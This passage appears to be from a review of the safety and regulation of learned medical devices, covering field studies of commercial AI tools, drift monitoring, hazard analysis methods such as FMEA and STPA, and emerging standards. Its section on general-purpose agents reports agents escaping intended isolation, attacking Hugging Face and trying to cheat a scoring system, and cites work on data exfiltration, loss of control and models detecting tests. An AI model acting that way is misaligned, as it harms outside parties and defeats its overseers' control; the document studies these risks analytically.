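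These figures may overstate the tool's accuracy. The researchers used radiologists' reports as the correct answers, so a clot that both the radiologist and the tool missed was counted as no clot. They also excluded 8,127 scans that radiologists had described as poor.

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three cleared tools on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, so the case mix was the same for each tool. The hospital used none of the tools in its own practice. Of the 176 patients with bleeding in or around the brain, the tools found 61%, 64% and 90%. The radiologists who first read the scans, mostly trainees, found 86%.

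The tools differed even more on the 24 bleeds that the first readers missed. The best tool found 17 of these, and the other two found three each. One of the weaker tools made 110 false findings, 85 of them on a normal fold between the halves of the brain or on nearby veins. A user could easily dismiss one such mistake, but the full list would show an engineer what to work on first.

Aidoc's tool performed best. The makers of the other two asked to remain anonymous, so a hospital that uses one of them cannot learn from the study that its tool performed poorly. Such poor results do not seem typical. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pooled 12 sets of results for commercial tools and found that they detected 89.9% of bleeds.

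Accuracy figures can also leave out scans that a tool fails to process. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that, on the scans it processed, a tool in daily use found 84.6% of clots in one period and 90.9% in a later one. It failed to process 22% of scans in the first period and 13% in the second. If clots were equally common on those scans, the tool found about 66% of all clots in the first period and 79% in the second. The samples were small (59 and 46 scans), so the improvement could be due to chance.

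### Changes over time

A model that works well when a hospital installs it may get worse later. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time. A review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks. Its performance changed only modestly but was mediocre on average, so drift was not its main problem.

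A model's performance may drop because of a change in equipment rather than in patients. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some breast cancer models still worked well with new software on the ultrasound machine and others did not. In such a case, the model's maker has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

Updating a model when its data change can improve its performance. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, in which a system detected harmful changes in the data without needing to know patients' outcomes. During the pandemic, a model that the researchers updated in response to such changes performed better than one they didn't update. The reported AUC difference of 0.44 is hard to accept, because random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

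Many hospitals would not notice a decline in a model's performance. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive, and dependent on someone establishing the correct answers.

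Large academic centres are better placed than community hospitals to monitor clinical models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it built, and note that few others have published practical experience. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) warns that community hospitals largely lack practical tools for monitoring. Published field studies therefore probably provide the least evidence about the hospitals where a fault would be hardest to notice.

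A small hospital could still check a sample by hand. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that a tool has labelled normal. If one in 200 of these shows disease, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one such case, but the hospital would need to read about 1,600 to tell reliably whether the rate had doubled.

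### Who found the faults

In the four main studies of commercial models, outside researchers or hospital doctors did the work, using records that hospitals already had.

| Model | Who found the problem | Data | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | University of Michigan researchers | 10 months of hospital records | Published three years after release |
| Cost-based model | Academics working with a hospital | Three years of patient records | Published four years after the last records |
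| Aidoc clot tools | Academic radiologists | Two years of scans | Published in September 2026 |
| Two anonymous bleeding tools | Stockholm radiologists | Five months of scans | Published nearly four years after the last scans |

None of these studies began with a recall or an adverse event report, and none appears to identify one that recorded the problem. The sepsis model was outside the device rules, so it was not subject to device recalls. The cost-based model was probably outside them too, because it allocated extra help rather than diagnosing disease. The clot and bleeding tools were inside the rules, but their faults appeared only when someone counted results across many patients, and event reports do not contain such counts.

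The studies cannot show how often firms find such faults themselves. If a firm notices a weakness and retrains its model without disclosing it, outside researchers have nothing to publish. Researchers may also be more likely to study tools they already distrust, and journals may prefer to publish surprising failures.

### Is enforcement the problem?

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that device makers already have a legal duty to monitor their products after release, so regulators need to enforce the law rather than change it. The cost-based model partly supports this reply, even though it was probably not a device, because its maker could test for the bias on data from millions of patients once someone asked. The Michigan study likewise used ordinary hospital records. If firms can find these faults with data they have or could obtain, a regulator could reasonably require them to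 look.

Enforcement works only if the firm can get patients' outcomes from hospitals, but hospitals may not share them or may not have compared them with the tool's answers. Adverse event reports do not solve this problem, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes them as probably insufficient because reporting rates are low.

A regulator also needs a standard to enforce, and, as with recalls, that standard depends largely on what the firm claimed. A result of 86.8% is a clear shortfall only if the firm promised 94.9% in any hospital. The case for enforcement is weaker for the older clots, of which the tool found 65.3%, because the public clearance summary gives no separate figure for them. The enforcement reply is therefore much more convincing for a large drop in overall accuracy than for a weakness in a group that nobody required the firm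 to measure.

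## Hazard analysis applied to learned systems

A firm will measure how well its tool finds older clots only if someone thinks to ask. Hazard analysis is meant to prompt such questions before release, so it mainly concerns the first step of capture, which is foreseeing a failure. It also guides the firm's choice of protections, some of which can work against failures nobody foresaw.

### ISO 14971 step by step

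ISO 14971 applies to every phase of a device's life and covers devices that consist only of software, according to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023) reproduces the standard's official guide in full. A companion guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, deals with machine learning. The firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis starts, so that the results cannot influence the criteria.

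The firm first describes the intended use, including the patients, the users and the setting. It also considers misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a clinic reusing a single-use device despite a warning. For the pneumonia tool, someone should ask at this stage whether the firm means to sell it only to the home hospital or to any hospital.

The firm next looks for hazards, using the guide's 37 questions, such as whether the device interprets data and whether a wrong or late answer could harm a patient. None of the questions mentions training data. The firm then looks for hazardous situations, in which people are exposed to a hazard. For the pneumonia tool, the main one is that the tool clears the X-ray of a patient who has pneumonia. A hazardous situation can arise even when a device works as intended, and this one does, because the firm promises only that the tool will find 90% of cases.

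The firm then estimates each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. The guide's example is an insulated wire inside an electrical device. The insulation has a 1 in 100 chance of cracking, and three further events each have a 1 in 10 chance: the insulation falls off, the user switches the device on, and the user removes the cover. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the user is exposed to a live wire. If one exposure in 1,000 is fatal, the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

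If a risk is too high, the firm should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings, instructions or training. For a ventilator whose software might fail and raise the air pressure, the guide suggests a blower too weak to produce a dangerous pressure, a valve that releases excess pressure, and an instruction to use only the manufacturer's hose.

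The firm judges the remaining, or residual, risk by the same criteria. If a risk is still too high and the firm cannot practicably reduce it further, it may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. The firm also judges the residual risk of the whole device. The guide warns that adding up the individual risks is not a valid way to do this.

After release, the firm must actively collect information and check it for previously unidentified hazards. The guide suggests that innovative technology may warrant more elaborate monitoring, including clinical follow-up studies, but leaves the choice to the firm. A firm that took this advice could find the kind of fault that outside researchers found in the field studies.

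### Why the probability of an unseen failure is unknown

The wire calculation is possible because a firm can test many wires and count the cracks. This method does not work for systematic faults, such as software errors, which appear only under certain conditions. One of the guide's examples is a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. The test's failure rate depends on how many patients have those variants, which a firm cannot find out if it does not know the variants exist.

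The pneumonia tool has the same problem. Its miss rate depends on the share of X-rays with a stamp, but nobody would measure that share unless they already suspected that the stamp affected the tool's output.

A long run of successful tests can show that a failure is rare only among cases from the same source as the tests. If a firm tests 1,000 random cases and never sees a particular failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure affects fewer than about 0.3% of cases from that source, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Suppose the test images come from one hospital, and the failure occurs only on images from a type of scanner that the hospital doesn't own. The firm could test a million images, see no failures and lower its limit to three in a million. At another hospital, where 30% of images come from that type of scanner, the failure could affect up to 30% of images.

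The guide lists software failures and poorly understood new hazards among the risks whose probability is hard to estimate. It advises firms to judge such risks by severity alone and to concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation, consistent with the IEC 62304 rule that firms must assume software will fail. The advice is sensible, but it gives firms no way to decide which of many possible causes to investigate first.

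### Three methods of finding hazards

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a device or the steps of a process. For each one, a team lists the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. The team usually scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked example in which a medical AI system is one step in a hospital's workflow.

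| Cause of a faulty prediction | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The analysis rightly puts the model first. But "non-robust model" could describe almost any weakness in a trained network, so an engineer reading that row would not know to look for a scanner's stamp.

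A team could come closer to catching a learned system's failures by analysing the training process instead of the finished network. Manufacturers already use FMEA on their production lines, and training is roughly the equivalent for a learned system. If the team listed "collect images from the wards" as a step and asked what could go wrong, someone might point out that ward patients are sicker than the device's intended patients and are scanned on a different machine.

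FMEA generally considers one fault at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. Its priority number is also questionable because, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the scores only rank failures, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A minor, frequent failure (severity 3, frequency 8) gets the same number as a serious, less frequent one (severity 8, frequency 3) if both are equally hard to detect.

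A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a harm down to its causes. For the pneumonia tool, the harm might be that a patient with pneumonia goes home untreated. This happens if the tool clears the X-ray and the radiologist also misses the disease, so the analyst joins those two events with an "and". The tool might clear the X-ray because the image is corrupt, because it belongs to another patient, or because the network gives it too low a score. The analyst could trace the failure of the infusion pump described earlier down to the faulty comparison in its code, but this branch stops at the low score because the network has no separate parts with known functions.

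System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. An accident can therefore happen even if no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method for people starting their first project. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. For every control action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could result in any of four cases:

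- The controller does not take the action.
- The controller takes it when it is unsafe.
- The controller takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might occur. At the second hospital, a radiologist might fail to order treatment because she believes the tool finds 92% of pneumonias there too. The firm might fail to warn her because nobody tells it what happened to the patients whose X-rays the tool cleared. The diagram would show this missing feedback, the same gap that in the field studies kept firms and hospitals from noticing faults.

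| Method | Likely entry for the pneumonia tool | What the entry omits |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The model gives a wrong answer | Which X-rays it gets wrong |
| Fault tree | The tool clears the X-ray and the radiologist misses the disease | Why the network gives a low score |
| STPA | The radiologist relies on an accuracy figure from another hospital | What the network learned to recognise |

All three methods can include the stamp once somebody suggests it. If nobody does, STPA seems the most useful, because better feedback would reveal the missed cases whatever their cause. The official guide to ISO 14971 describes FMEA and fault trees but not STPA, which firms are still free to use.

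### Trials on learned systems

Early studies collected practitioners' opinions of the methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, introduced them to FMEA and STPA, and asked how they might use them. The results suggested that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and the participants gave first impressions, so the study cannot show whether either method finds real faults.

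Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. They argue that analysing the training data and the model separately misses hazards that arise from interactions between components or from how a company develops the system.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI company that does research on confidential code using an agent it does not fully trust. The analysis started from a list of 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, through four unsafe control actions. The causes it found included technical ones, such as a memory reset that nobody checks, and organisational ones, such as staff delaying a shutdown because they are under pressure to finish a project.

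The analysis identified causes that were not explicit in an earlier published safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was never meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Because the company is imaginary, nobody can check the list against actual failures there.

Later studies have extended STPA to other learned systems. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method's steps to systems trained by reinforcement learning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as it was trained and still cause a hazard, which describes the coin agent well.

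Medical physicists have tried FMEA on automated radiotherapy planning. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes an analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that outlines organs and tumours and plans the treatment. The analysis found 290 failure modes, and the largest group concerned the steps in which people edit, review and upload the outlines. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had specialists use four language models to look for failure modes in the same tool that experts had missed. This could produce a longer list, but a longer list may still omit the failures that matter.

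None of these trials appears to have compared the hazards it found with failures that later occurred in the same learned system. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a long analysis is also thorough.

### How well analysts foresee real incidents

Researchers have made similar comparisons for work that did not involve learned systems. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with incident reports. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of 22 incidents (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports.

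Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did the same for lung radiotherapy. Their team listed 36 failure modes in about 30 hours of staff time, and the list covered 25 of 38 incidents (66%). Most of the 13 it missed were delays or problems with appointment times. One was a technical fault in producing a treatment plan, which the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable.

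These figures probably overstate how well teams foresee incidents. In both studies, the incidents had happened before the analysis, in services the teams knew well. A firm developing a new learned device has no such experience. Hospital staff may also have left some incidents unreported, and those could be easier or harder to foresee.

Incident reports can also improve an analysis. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a radiotherapy department collected 304 reports over about 15 months and found 133 of them relevant to its FMEA, including all six adverse events and 31 of 32 near misses. This method works only for failures that staff notice, so it would do little to reveal a shortcut whose effects look like ordinary errors.

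The best-designed comparison comes from aviation. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a project in which experts from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The experts learned about problems that had occurred in use only after the analysis. They found that STPA had revealed real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

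These findings are encouraging, but they come from the participants' own surveys and evaluations, and Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. A similar trial on devices that use machine learning would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give analysts the design records of a device whose faults are known but not widely publicised, and count how many of those faults the analysts foresee.

### The argument from an independent barrier

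Defenders of the inherited system do not have to claim that analysts can foresee every cause. They can argue as follows:

1. A firm can list a harm, such as an insulin overdose, without knowing what might cause it.
2. The firm assumes that the learned component will fail.
3. The firm adds a barrier that prevents the harm and does not depend on the component.
4. The barrier therefore prevents the harm whatever makes the component fail, including causes that nobody has thought of.

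The ventilator's pressure valve, for example, opens at a set pressure, whether the excess comes from a programmer's mistake or from something a network learned. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires the barrier to detect danger without help from the component and not to fail for the same reason or at the same time.

An insulin doser can meet these conditions. Suppose a learned controller doses a patient who needs 8 units for a large meal, and a separate circuit limits the pump to 8 units in any four hours. If the controller calls for 80 units, the patient receives 8. A faulty glucose sensor could cause the controller's error but would not affect the circuit, which only counts units.

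The circuit protects only against overdoses above its limit. Suppose the controller has the noon-lunch fault described earlier and gives 8 units to a patient who has not eaten. If the patient's blood glucose starts at 8 millimoles per litre and each unit lowers it by 2, two units bring it down to 4, around the point where it becomes too low. The other six could be dangerous, but the circuit would allow them. The firm could add a second glucose sensor that stops the pump when the level falls, but this would not remove the insulin already given. The argument therefore holds for the massive overdose, but the firm has to list the other harms and find a barrier for each.

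The pneumonia tool is a harder case because the only barrier against its errors is a radiologist. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 of every 100 pneumonias, and with the tool she correctly diagnoses every case it flags.

| How the radiologist works | Missed per 100 at the home hospital | Missed per 100 at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10 | 10 |
| With the tool, but judging every X-ray independently | 0.8 | 4 |
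| With the tool, accepting every "no pneumonia" | 8 | 40 |

If her errors are independent of the tool's, the barrier works well even at the second hospital. But at the home hospital, she could accept every answer the tool gives and still miss fewer cases than she would alone, so her experience there would give her good reason to trust it. If she also accepted every answer at the second hospital, she would miss four times as many cases as she would without the tool. The tool does more harm than good there if she fails to catch more than a quarter of the pneumonias it misses.

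The figures are invented, and few radiologists would accept every answer. But even a sceptical radiologist is not a fully independent barrier, because a faint pneumonia is hard for both her and the tool to detect. There is also some evidence that people correct fewer errors than one might hope. Doctors undid little of the bias in the cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and the radiotherapy analysis found more failure modes in human editing, review and uploading than in any other group of steps.

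A hospital can make the barrier more independent by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the tool's. This would largely restore the third premise, but it would also remove most of the time the tool is supposed to save. If the firm instead relies on an instruction to check every X-ray carefully, it uses the kind of control that the Bureau of Indian Standards' guide ranks last.

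### Systems without a fixed intended use

Hazard analysis under ISO 14971 starts from a device's intended use. A firm that sells a pneumonia tool can list who will use it, on which patients, and what happens if it is wrong. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent cannot make a comparable list, because the agent might write software one day and search medical records the next.

An incident in July 2026 shows why stating a purpose may not be enough. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared service. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat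 the scoring system. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes this as the first confirmed public example of AI models carrying out an entire break-in by themselves against an organisation that had nothing to do with the test.

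OpenAI could have written down the test's clear purpose as an intended use, but that would not have confined the agents to it. The intended use of most medical devices is a good guide to their possible hazards because the devices can do little else. An infusion pump can deliver too much or too little of a drug, but it cannot break into another company's computers. For an agent, the analyst has to start from everything the system can do, which its developer may not fully know.

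Parts of the inherited approach still apply. A developer can list damage to outsiders as a harm, assume the agents will try to cause it, and add barriers to prevent it. The barrier here was isolation, and it failed because the agents shared a service. OpenAI reports that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This suggests that a developer should not assume protections designed for one use will be in place for another.

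*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a more general requirement that safeguards match the model's actual abilities at all times. If the model's abilities outgrow the safeguards, the developer must notice this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. This requirement replaces intended use with measured ability, which is a reasonable substitute if developers can measure ability reliably. Reliable measurement is harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

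A medical firm can often avoid the problem by restricting what a general model can affect. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records, and staff start asking it about drug doses. The guide to ISO 14971 tells firms to watch for growing use outside the intended purpose, so the firm should notice this use if it can see the questions. The firm can also deny the model access to the prescribing system. That would stop the model from placing a wrong order for any reason, but a doctor could still read a wrong dose in a summary and order it herself.

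## Rules written for learned medical devices

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to write rules for learned devices. Several of these texts date from 2026, so nobody yet knows how well they work. But they do show which failures the rules are meant to address, what firms are expected to do about each, and whether anyone can enforce those measures.

### Changes authorized in advance

A firm that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to send FDA a new submission. This discourages retraining, which can alter every parameter in a neural network. In December 2022 Congress let FDA authorize predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. Each plan describes the changes, explains how the firm will test them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks.

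The maker of the pneumonia tool might propose this plan:

| Part of the plan | What the firm proposes |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the same network on new chest X-rays of adults, without adding diseases or patient groups |
| Method of testing | Try each new version on 100 confirmed pneumonias and release it only if it finds at least 90 |
| Impact assessment | A new version may miss patients whom the old one found, so the firm will compare their answers and keep the old version ready |

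Suppose all 100 test cases come from the home hospital, and the firm retrains the tool on 5,000 more images from there. The new version relies even more heavily on the scanner's stamp. It finds 95 of the 100 cases at the home hospital, but the share it finds at the second hospital falls from 60% to 55%. The firm may release it at once, because it has done everything it promised in its plan. If the plan had also required testing on 100 cases from the second hospital, the new version would have failed.

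The firm then retrains the tool on images from 20 hospitals, and the new version finds 93% of cases at the home hospital and 91% at the second. It passes under either plan, and the second hospital gets a much better tool without waiting for FDA. A change control plan therefore speeds up both good and bad changes, and its testing method determines which ones get through.

The plan should also limit how many versions the firm can test. A version whose true detection rate is only 85% has about a 10% chance of finding at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen pneumonias. If the firm can make ten such versions, test each on a fresh set and release the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

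The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026) suggests that these plans could also cover retraining a device on a particular hospital's own data. It comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules. Such retraining could suit the second hospital well, but copies of the tool would no longer be identical. If 20 hospitals each have their own version, good results at one are weak evidence about the other 19, so each version needs its own test. The draft therefore stresses version control and the ability to return to an earlier version.

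IMDRF is also preparing a separate document on the plans. According to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled Working Group* (2026), a consultation in late 2025 drew 143 comments from ten stakeholders. Some stakeholders wanted to apply the plans more widely, and others asked how a firm gets permission to modify a plan. The group expected to submit a final draft in September 2026.

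### Advice for the whole life cycle

The April draft follows a device from planning to retirement in eight steps. Much of its advice would help with the pneumonia tool. It says manufacturers should make sure their data represent the scanners and hospitals where the device will be used, as well as the patients. They should test the model on separate data to see whether it works outside its training environment, and stress-test it under imperfect conditions. After release, they should track performance by site and by patient group where feasible, and decide in advance how large a drop will trigger an investigation. A firm that did all this would probably find the gap between 92% and 60%, even if nobody had thought of the stamp.

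The draft also recommends building in ways to tell whether a problem comes from the model or from the ordinary software around it. The adverse event reports on the TruDi sinus system were not enough to determine this. The draft suggests investigating when clinicians often override a device that seems to be working normally, since they may have stopped trusting it.

IMDRF's advice on choosing features is less useful for images. Its example is a tool that predicts premature birth from factors such as the mother's age and previous premature births. A developer can review that list and remove anything medically implausible, but a network that reads X-rays learns its own features from pixels. IMDRF accepts that scientific evidence for a feature may be incomplete, and suggests that testing on a wide variety of datasets might compensate.

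The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so it creates no duties, and each country can adopt as much of it as it likes. It also acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals for much of the data they need for monitoring, but it can only advise the two to agree on who does what.

FDA's own life cycle document is a draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that a submission explain how the firm managed its data and how the device performed in different groups of patients, and in some cases include a plan for monitoring performance after release. FDA issued the draft for comment, not implementation. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules, though a reviewer could still question a firm that ignored them.

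### Guidance on machine learning risks

ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, is the companion guide on machine learning to the risk management standard ISO 14971. It explains clause by clause what the standard means for a learned device. It adds no new process or requirements.

The final draft of the guide recommends that the risk management team include people who understand how developers train models, people who know the clinical workflow, and people who can judge what the results mean in practice. Such a team is more likely to suggest the stamp, because a radiographer knows that the ward scanner is for patients too ill to move, while an engineer may see only a mark in the corner of an image.

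The draft's definition of overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to its training data, nearly describes a shortcut. One possible cause it gives is learning from "non-essential features" that do not generalize. To detect overfitting, the draft recommends looking for a significant difference between errors on the training data and on separate test data. This check would miss the pneumonia tool's reliance on the stamp if both sets came from the home hospital, because stamps would be equally common in both.

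In its commentary *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the testing and certification organisation NSF considers the guide's table of hazards its most practical part. The table's 15 rows link hazards such as poor data, overfitting, bias and excessive trust to the harms they could cause and possible controls. NSF also finds the guide demanding about what happens after release. Where performance monitoring matters for safety, the guide calls for the risk management plan to state what will trigger retraining, when the firm will return to an older version, and how often it will check for drift, a gradual change in data or performance.

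But the guide seldom sets specific limits. NSF notes that the guide mentions thresholds for detecting drift, and sample sizes, but doesn't elaborate on either. Two firms could both have a threshold on file, even if one investigates when the share of pneumonias found drops below 90% and the other waits until it drops below 70%.

The guide does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The catalogue summary of an August 2025 draft did not mention this exclusion. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models are machine learning models under the guide's own definition. For instance, it is unclear what a firm should do if its device uses a language model only to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent". Firms therefore get the least help with the systems whose abilities are hardest to list.

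### Duties about data

IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), also known as IEC PAS 63621, is worded much more firmly. The specification covers the data used to train and test models, from planning to disposal, and much of it sets out what the manufacturer "shall" do. The manufacturer must decide which characteristics of the data matter for the intended use, set acceptance criteria for them, explain its choices, and check every dataset against the criteria. If a dataset fails, the manufacturer must find out whether the fault lies in the data or in the process that produced them. That should help if it later needs to trace why a model went wrong.

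The specification also defines "data of unknown provenance" (DOUP), which extends the idea of SOUP to data. An example would be a folder of X-rays with no record of which hospital took them.

The duty most relevant to shortcuts is to document how the data cover the intended patients and the conditions of use. A firm that lists scanner type as one of those conditions must show that its data include each type. But a model can still learn a shortcut from data that cover every scanner. Suppose the firm collects 1,000 training images, half from the ward scanner and half from the main X-ray department.

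| Scanner | Images with pneumonia | Images without pneumonia | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward scanner | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Main department | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The two scanners are equally represented, as are patients with and without pneumonia, yet a model that used only the ward scanner's stamp would be right 80% of the time. To find the problem, the firm has to compare the scanners with the diagnoses instead of checking each separately. The specification could cover this, since it requires firms to include "relevant statistical properties" in their data requirements where appropriate, but someone has to realise that the link between scanner and diagnosis is relevant.

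A firm can also leave out data planning for learning methods that do not take data as input, if it documents its reasons. IEC gives reinforcement learning as an example, since the system generates its own data as it learns. Reinforcement learning produced the coin agent, and it could train an insulin controller to rely on lunch being at noon.

Despite the exemption, the firm must still specify, as applicable, what the system should learn and the rules for generating its data. An insulin firm that wrote down the rules of its simulator might notice that every simulated patient ate at noon, but the duty does not require it to look for things that never vary.

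IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, so their "shall" requirements bind only firms that claim to conform, unless a regulator or customer requires conformity. IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years.

### The second edition of IEC 62304

Trade publications disagree about how close the new edition of the software standard is to publication. MedDeviceGuide expected IEC to publish it by August 2026. Critical Software reports that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that the text is now stable. If the text were stable, firms could start rewriting their procedures with some confidence.

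The standards bodies' own records point to an earlier stage. The new edition, IEC's *Health software*, was registered as a committee draft in April 2025, according to its project entry. National committees comment on such a draft well before the final vote. The plan that IEC's medical equipment committee submitted in April 2026 sets 2028 as the target for publication (IEC, 2026). The Johner Institute attributes the delay to the almost 1,500 comments on the first committee draft, and reports that the working group was about to issue a second in July 2026. It expects no final draft before 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029.

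The second edition should therefore be treated as a committee draft that may still change considerably. The previous attempt got further than this one has, but it still failed. CENELEC's *Health software* (2021), the European record of that attempt, shows that CENELEC dropped it at the enquiry stage, which comes after the committee drafts.

The new edition will apply to software that uses machine learning, but its AI-specific provisions are unlikely to be mandatory. In the talk that Jama Software recapped, Kaestner said the first committee draft had new requirements for AI planning, though AI was deliberately not going to be a significant part of the standard. IntuitionLabs, citing the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that the working draft of July 2026 covers AI in an informative annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

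The scope statement leaves an even larger gap, because IEC excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software. It refers users to other standards for AI's particular performance problems. Reliance on a stamp is an emergent characteristic, since no programmer put it there, so a firm could conform fully to the new edition without looking for it.

The draft also replaces the three safety classes with two levels, a general change that may matter more for the pneumonia tool than anything in the AI annex. As IntuitionLabs describes IEC's proposal, software qualifies for the lower level only if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. The firm's argument for class A, that a radiologist reads every film, would probably fail this test, because a missed pneumonia is a hazardous situation even if someone catches it later.

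*Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (DIN, 2026) is the German edition of a draft IEC standard that may eventually cover some of what IEC 62304 leaves out. The draft was open for comment until 24 September 2026.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest towards making such rules legally binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, acknowledges in its 2025 guidance that EU device law does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds requirements for those risks, and a device containing a high-risk AI system must meet both sets of rules (MDCG, 2025).

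An AI device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Its manufacturer must then manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and monitor the device after release. The duties on data are the most relevant to shortcuts. The manufacturer must examine its data for possible biases, and the data must reflect the particular setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A manufacturer that tested its pneumonia tool at only one hospital before offering it to hospitals across Europe would struggle to argue that it had met these duties.

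The start date of these duties is less certain than their content. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as August 2028. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. A manufacturer planning a product in those months could not be sure when the duties would start, or whether device law would replace them.

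### Six failures and what the texts require

The table compares four of these texts on six failures of learned systems. "Described" means a text covers the problem without using its usual name. The entries for ISO/TS 24971-2 are based partly on NSF's account of the specification's hazard table.

| Failure | ISO/TS 24971-2 | IEC PAS 63621 | IMDRF draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Described, action advised | Described, action required | Named, action advised | Described, action required |
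| Drift | Named, action advised | Described, action required | Named, action advised | Described, action required |
| Shortcuts | Described as overfitting, action advised | Not named | Described as confounding, action advised | Not named |
| Subgroup gaps | Named as bias, action advised | Named as bias, action required | Named, action advised | Named as bias, action required |
| Goal misgeneralization | Not a listed topic | Not named | Not named | Not named |
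| Different behaviour under test | Not a listed topic | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Does the text bind? | No | Only firms that claim to conform | No | Yes, when its device duties apply |

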